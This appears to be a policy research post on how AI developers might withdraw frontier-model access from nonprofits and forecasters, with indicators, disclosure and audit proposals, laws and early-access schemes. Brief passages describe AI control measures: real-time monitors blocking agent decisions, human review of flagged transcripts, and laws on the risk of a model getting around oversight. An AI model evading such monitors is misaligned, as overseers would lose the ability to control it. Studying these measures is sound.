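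Nonprofits depend on what developers choose to offer, and their experience in 2026 was mixed. METR said publicly that OpenAI had let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before release. Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable 5 without the restriction on AI development, according to a comment on the original post by someone familiar with its access. A researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the long-term effects of AI, said that in about five days of use Fable "reasonably often" blocked strategy work, which was mostly reviewing documents and thinking problems through. The post had predicted that safeguards would not be much of an obstacle. The replies are evidence against this, but they come from a handful of people and from the model's first weeks.

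Money is a smaller problem for the best-funded nonprofits. The post's author thinks philanthropists could spend billions of dollars on AI labour if developers sold them the best models without a markup. A university department couldn't spend that much. Academics who study how models work may also need to retrain a model or look inside it, which a chat interface doesn't allow. They can do both with open-weight models, so they would lose less than forecasters in that respect, but their findings might not hold for the stronger models that only developers can examine.

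Individual forecasters have no leverage over developers. Hobbyists and students built seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, and they bought access to the same models as everyone else. No testing agreement or security programme would cover them, and a developer that sold its best model only to large, vetted customers would probably never know it had cut off some of the best forecasters in the field.

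## What outsiders can see, and how their access could be protected

The easiest evidence for outsiders to collect shows whether customers have lost access, but evidence of whether the chips that served them went to research is mostly inside the companies. For example, anyone can see a model's price change on the day it happens, while outsiders may never learn when a developer's staff first used an unreleased model.

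### Five indicators

| Indicator | Who holds the data | How often outsiders see it | What it can help rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access lag | The developer | Occasionally, in a system card | A lack of releases because research has slowed |
| Serving compute in absolute terms | The developer, and cloud companies for resold models | Rarely, and mostly as estimates or spending | A falling share caused only by growth |
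| In-house inference | The developer | Rarely | Chips moving to another product instead |
| Usage limits after new capacity arrives | The developer and its customers | Within days of a change | A temporary shortage |
| Prices | Everyone, for models on sale | Whenever they change | Higher chip costs |

If a developer releases nothing for nine months, its research may have slowed, or its staff may have been using a better model for eight of those months. Outsiders can tell which only if they know the date of first internal use. They know the 105-day lag for Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic published that date for Mythos Preview. Other developers could include the same date in every system card with almost no effort. But if the card comes out with the model, outsiders learn that the developer was holding the model back only after it has been released. They also can't tell from the lag alone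 whether the cause was a shortage of chips or a safety problem.

The absolute amount of compute used to serve customers is harder to find. Epoch AI's estimates combine research, training and inference, so they can show that a developer's total compute is growing but not whether any of the growth went to customers. Quarterly accounts report spending, which depends on chip prices as well as the amount of compute.

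Data on in-house inference helps show where the chips went. If serving falls by ten units while in-house inference rises by ten, the developer has probably moved chips from one to the other. If in-house inference stays flat, the chips may have gone to another product, but they may also have gone to agent-launched experiments, which don't count as inference. A complete record would have to link each experiment to the agent that started it.

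Customers can monitor usage limits without the developer's help. A university group could run the same set of tasks every week on each subscription plan and record how many it finishes before hitting the cap. The tasks need to stay the same because a developer can change how it measures use, as Google did in May. If the caps stay tight for months after a large data centre opens, a temporary shortage is a poor explanation. Demand may still have grown as fast as capacity, though, so the test works best alongside figures for the compute used to serve customers.

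Prices are the easiest indicator to collect, but they are the hardest to interpret because strong demand and a transfer of chips to research would both push them up. If a developer charges more per token while the rent on its chips is falling, outsiders can rule out rising costs as the reason, but not strong demand.

### Anthropic's three measurements

On 17 September 2026, days after Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic published three measurements that it wants other developers to adopt. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee Anthropic's agents, and how the company allocates compute.

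IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the first measurement works. Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff and agents did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated each kind on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working entirely alone). In August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work entirely alone.

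This index measures a possible motive for withdrawing access, because a company whose agents lead more research has more use for chips. It doesn't measure the chips themselves. Claude also grades its own company's work, so outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if people from another organisation regraded a sample.

The second measurement concerns control of the agents. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and its real-time monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. A developer could do well on this measurement even if it gave no customers access to its models.

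Anthropic's compute measurement is the most relevant to outside access. The company calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Its first snapshot covered one week in July. According to IT之家, the measurement shows how compute is divided between AI development and safety research. To detect withdrawal, outsiders would also need to know how much compute serves customers, over many weeks.

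### Proposals for regular disclosure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, proposes 14 metrics, two of which directly concern compute. One breaks down a company's computing operations into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, in-house inference and service to outside users. A developer could produce the figures by using one program to label the jobs on its clusters and another to label its agents' logs.

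The other metric is the share of research spending that goes to compute. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on its researchers and $700 million on their compute, a share of 70%. If it doubles the compute, the share rises to 82%. That happens whether the added chips come from a new data centre or previously served customers, so the metric can signal automation but not withdrawal. According to the paper, bigger training runs, more expensive chips or waste could also raise it.

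The paper rates the compute breakdown as highly sensitive, because rivals could learn from it how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. It suggests that governments collect the breakdown in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Those totals could easily hide one developer's cut in the compute that serves its customers. If five developers each use 20 units to serve customers, and one cuts back to five while the others grow to 25, the industry total rises from 100 to 105 even though the first company's customers have lost three-quarters of their compute.

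Most of the 14 metrics record automation that has already happened, as the paper acknowledges, so a government might not see the figures until after the best time to act. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and could understate automation if they feared intervention.

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed that developers report on their internally deployed models every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. Each report would cover what the models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards apply and who governs their use. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details.

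If a developer objected to answering everything, the paper would give priority to four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the developer watch for, and how would it respond?
2. How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safety measures apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

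The second question would be the most useful to forecasters, because an honest answer every quarter would help them avoid mistaking a longer access lag for slower progress, even if they couldn't use the model.

The full list also includes the proportion of in-house inference that runs on internally deployed models, but this figure would not reveal a transfer of compute from customers. For example, a developer might run half of its ten units of in-house inference on unreleased models, then take 30 units from customers and split them the same way. Its in-house inference would quadruple, but the reported proportion would still be half. Under the paper's broad definition, a public model that writes training code also counts as internally deployed, so two companies could interpret the measure differently and report figures that can't be compared.

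Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal deployment had lasted, but gave this question lower priority. That is reasonable for a paper about safety, since a model's freedom to act matters more than its age. However, the length of deployment is the most useful number for outsiders trying to measure the access lag.

### Audited compute accounts

Lifland (November 2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should regularly report how they divide compute among AI research, safety research and outside users, and that independent auditors should check the reports. The aim is to make a slowdown of AI development enforceable, but the reports would also reveal a shift of compute from outside users to research.

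*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its compute use. The company would log every job with its owner or account, the type of chip, the hours used and, where relevant, the model. It would then convert the hours to a common unit, classify the jobs using both AI and human judgement, and estimate how much compute sat idle. It would publish the results about every two weeks, and an auditor would verify them.

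The log would also link each research job to the agent that started it. Auditors could then add the compute used by agents' experiments, which the in-house inference figures leave out, to the compute the agents use for thinking.

An auditor has to check that the jobs on the known chips are what the developer claims, and that the developer has no other chips. Lifland points out that a developer could disguise research as serving customers, by having a supposedly external model do the work and bringing the results back inside. The compute recorded as serving customers would look ample while ordinary customers got less. This is harder to detect when customers forbid the developer to keep their data, because the auditor can't read those transcripts.

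Dean and Larsen think a robust audit could limit the error to about 6%. In their invented example, customers get 19% of a company's compute. If the 6% is a share of all compute, the error could hide a cut of nearly a third in what customers get. An audit accurate enough to enforce a limit on research could therefore still miss a serious loss of access. The reports would need to give total compute as well as percentages.

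The same proposal would have companies move compute from internal research to customers. In the example, work on AI capabilities falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and customers' share rises to 51%, about 2.7 times what it was. Customers would have to want that much compute at prices the developer would accept. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, give a reason to exempt customers' use from any limit on research: outside access spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

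None of these proposals includes a count of the requests a developer turned away. Without that number, a fall in serving compute could mean that customers lost access, that demand fell, or that the model needed less compute per request. A count of requests refused because of limits would help, though it would miss people who gave up or never subscribed.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates general-purpose models after a developer puts them on the EU market. The Act's preamble excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that the rules don't cover an unreleased model that writes training code, but a regulator could reply that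 the model is essential to the products it helps to build.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, requires more detail. Charnock and colleagues cite its requirement that a report on each model describe how the developer has used it, including to develop and evaluate other models. But the developer prepares that report for the model's launch on the EU market, so keeping a model internal for longer may delay the report, and a model that never goes on sale may not need one.

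Kwon and Casper found three gaps when they examined EU and US rules from 2025. The rules don't make clear which internal systems they cover. They rely on assessments at particular moments, although an internal system can change continuously. Regulators also know much less than the companies do about the systems running internally.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers internal use more directly. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a strong model trained with less compute can fall outside it. Under its stricter rules, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how they review those risks before using a model extensively inside the company. These developers must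 also send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments, normally every quarter.

New York's RAISE Act has similar wording on internal use and also requires confidential quarterly summaries, according to Charnock and colleagues. Officials could learn about a risky model from these summaries long before it goes on sale. But both laws are about catastrophic risk, and neither requires developers to publish how they divide their compute. A company that kept up its safety duties could turn away all its customers without breaking either law.

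### Approval before release

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

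Requiring approval before release could lengthen the access lag. If a 60-day review had begun only after Anthropic finished its own tests of Fable 5, the model's 105-day lag would have grown to 165 days. At the recent rate of progress, outsiders would have fallen about another 2.3 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The review might have added no time if officials had tested the model while Anthropic was building its safeguards.

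If a model needs approval only for release, the developer's researchers can use it while everyone else waits. Requiring approval for internal research use too would make both groups wait, but it would intrude much further into the company's work.

A review would also make it harder to tell why outsiders are waiting. A developer short of chips could apply late, answer questions slowly and blame the regulator. Publishing the dates of the application, each request for information and the decision would expose most of this. Some of those dates would reveal that a new model exists, so a developer would probably ask to keep them secret until release.

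### Inspecting a model and using it

Outside evaluators, like government testers, may be allowed to inspect a model but not to use it for other work. A policy institute needs enough runs to work on its own questions, and the freedom to publish the answers. METR's visit to Anthropic is an example of access for inspection. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data for the assessment. The tokens were enough for that, but they didn't give other nonprofits a better tool for forecasting disease or unemployment.

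Inspecting the internal models can reduce the harm from a longer lag, because forecasters would know how good the models are. Outsiders would need to use the models to replace the analysis they lose, so a government that wanted both benefits would have to negotiate for use as well as inspection.

### Early access for public-interest work

A developer could give nonprofits, universities and small government departments its newest model before general release, with a guaranteed amount of use. Project Glasswing is a precedent for early access, though Anthropic chose the partners for their role in securing software.

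The cost would be small for a large developer. If 200 organisations each got $50,000 of use at list prices, the total would be $10 million, a tenth of what Anthropic promised in credits to the Glasswing partners. Each organisation could make about 6,000 forecasts at $8 each. The developer would probably spend less than the list price to provide this access, but during a compute shortage it would also lose the research or sales that the same chips could have supported.

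A grant in dollars protects outsiders' access only weakly, because the developer can raise its prices or lower its usage limits. A promise of a fixed number of runs a week would still hold if prices rose. It would also need to specify the model and how long the model may reason, or the developer could meet the promise with a weaker version.

The security objection is strongest when the model is new. Each additional organisation with access gives attackers more accounts to steal and rivals more ways to collect answers for distillation. An organisation that uses the model through an API can't leak the model's parameters, but someone who steals the organisation's password can still run the model. Limits on each account, strong identity checks and monitoring would reduce the risk. But these measures would also let the developer see which policy questions its critics are working on, so sensitive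 projects would need stricter privacy terms.

The risk of misuse depends partly on which version of the model the developer offers. A think tank that studies pensions doesn't need a model without biology or hacking safeguards. It could use the version intended for the public, once those safeguards work. Until then, giving access to a small trusted group may still be acceptable, but there has to be a better reason than convenience. Researchers who need to test dangerous abilities could apply for access separately.

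Choosing the organisations may be the hardest part. A developer could favour friendly institutes, or drop one that published an embarrassing result. An earlier forum discussion proposed asking whether PauseAI UK could use the model, which is a useful test because that group opposes what the developers are doing. An independent panel could choose from applicants by published criteria, with a lottery if too many qualified. The developer could still refuse someone on security grounds, but it would have to give the panel its reasons. Individual forecasters would need a separate way to get access, since many of the best aren't affiliated with an institution.

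A fixed programme also has a political weakness, because a company that gives early access to 200 respectable organisations might face less criticism for withdrawing the model from everyone else.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk-assessment teams have. It says they will verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the three it published. The evaluators could also check when staff first used a model and whether Anthropic moved compute away from customers.

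METR's work shows what insiders can add. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. In the private version, Anthropic also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

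The wording mattered because the company uses such estimates to judge risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little basis for that finding.

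The number of people needed is modest. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks. Keeping a team of that size at each of five developers all year would take 12 or 13 people. A full audit of compute would take more, and most people with the right skills have worked for one of the companies.

Secrecy is the larger obstacle. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and told METR that it was removing details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That helps, but outsiders still can't check most of the strongest evidence.

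For access, evaluators could publish a few answers that reveal less than a full breakdown of compute:

- Did the amount of compute serving customers fall this quarter?
- Did in-house inference and agents' experiments use more compute?
- For how many days have staff been using the best unreleased model?

Rivals would still learn from the last answer that a new model exists, so the evaluator might have to delay the answer or give a range. A range of one to three months would be enough for most forecasters.

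Evaluators also depend on the companies that let them in. A developer that can choose its evaluators and end their access may get gentler reports, even if nobody intends it. Government evaluators like those in the SAFE AI Act draft would be harder to dismiss. But officials would then see valuable commercial secrets, and a government that wanted the model for its own purposes might not inspect it neutrally.

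### Rules against favouring the developer's own products

A neutrality rule would stop a developer from giving its own products better access to a model than it gives competing products. The cases Brookings collected, including Anthropic's decisions to cut off Windsurf and xAI, show why customers might want one. The EU's Digital Markets Act has a related rule that bars the largest online platforms from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies.

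A weak neutrality rule for AI models would require a developer to give notice and a reason before cutting off a customer. A stronger one would require the developer to offer a model through its API on the same day it started using the model in its own coding tool. The strongest would also require equal prices and usage limits, so a subscription that covered Claude Code would have to cover OpenClaw on the same terms.

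There is a good case for advance notice because it places little burden on the developer and gives customers time to test a replacement. Equal release dates would protect companies such as Cursor from competing against a product with a newer model. They would also help forecasters who build their own tools, if the rule covered all API customers, not just large businesses.

Equal prices are harder to justify, because third-party agents that run all night can cost more to serve. A fair rule would let a developer charge all users for the compute they consume, but not charge extra because a request came from a rival's program. Someone would have to audit the costs, and the developer might respond by ending flat-rate plans for everyone.

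The rule also needs a security exception, so that a developer doesn't have to sell to a company it has caught distilling its model or using stolen accounts. But developers could use this exception as an excuse to refuse any competitor, so a refused customer should be able to appeal to somebody outside the developer. For dangerous abilities, the rule could require developers to treat customers who pass the same checks equally.

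A neutrality rule also does little to stop a developer from moving compute to research. If a developer halves the compute for its own products and for everyone else's, it has treated them equally. If it keeps its newest model out of all products and gives it only to research agents, it hasn't favoured any product, so the rule doesn't apply. Extending the rule to research use would cover this, but it would effectively require a developer to release any model that its own researchers use, including one whose safeguards aren't ready.
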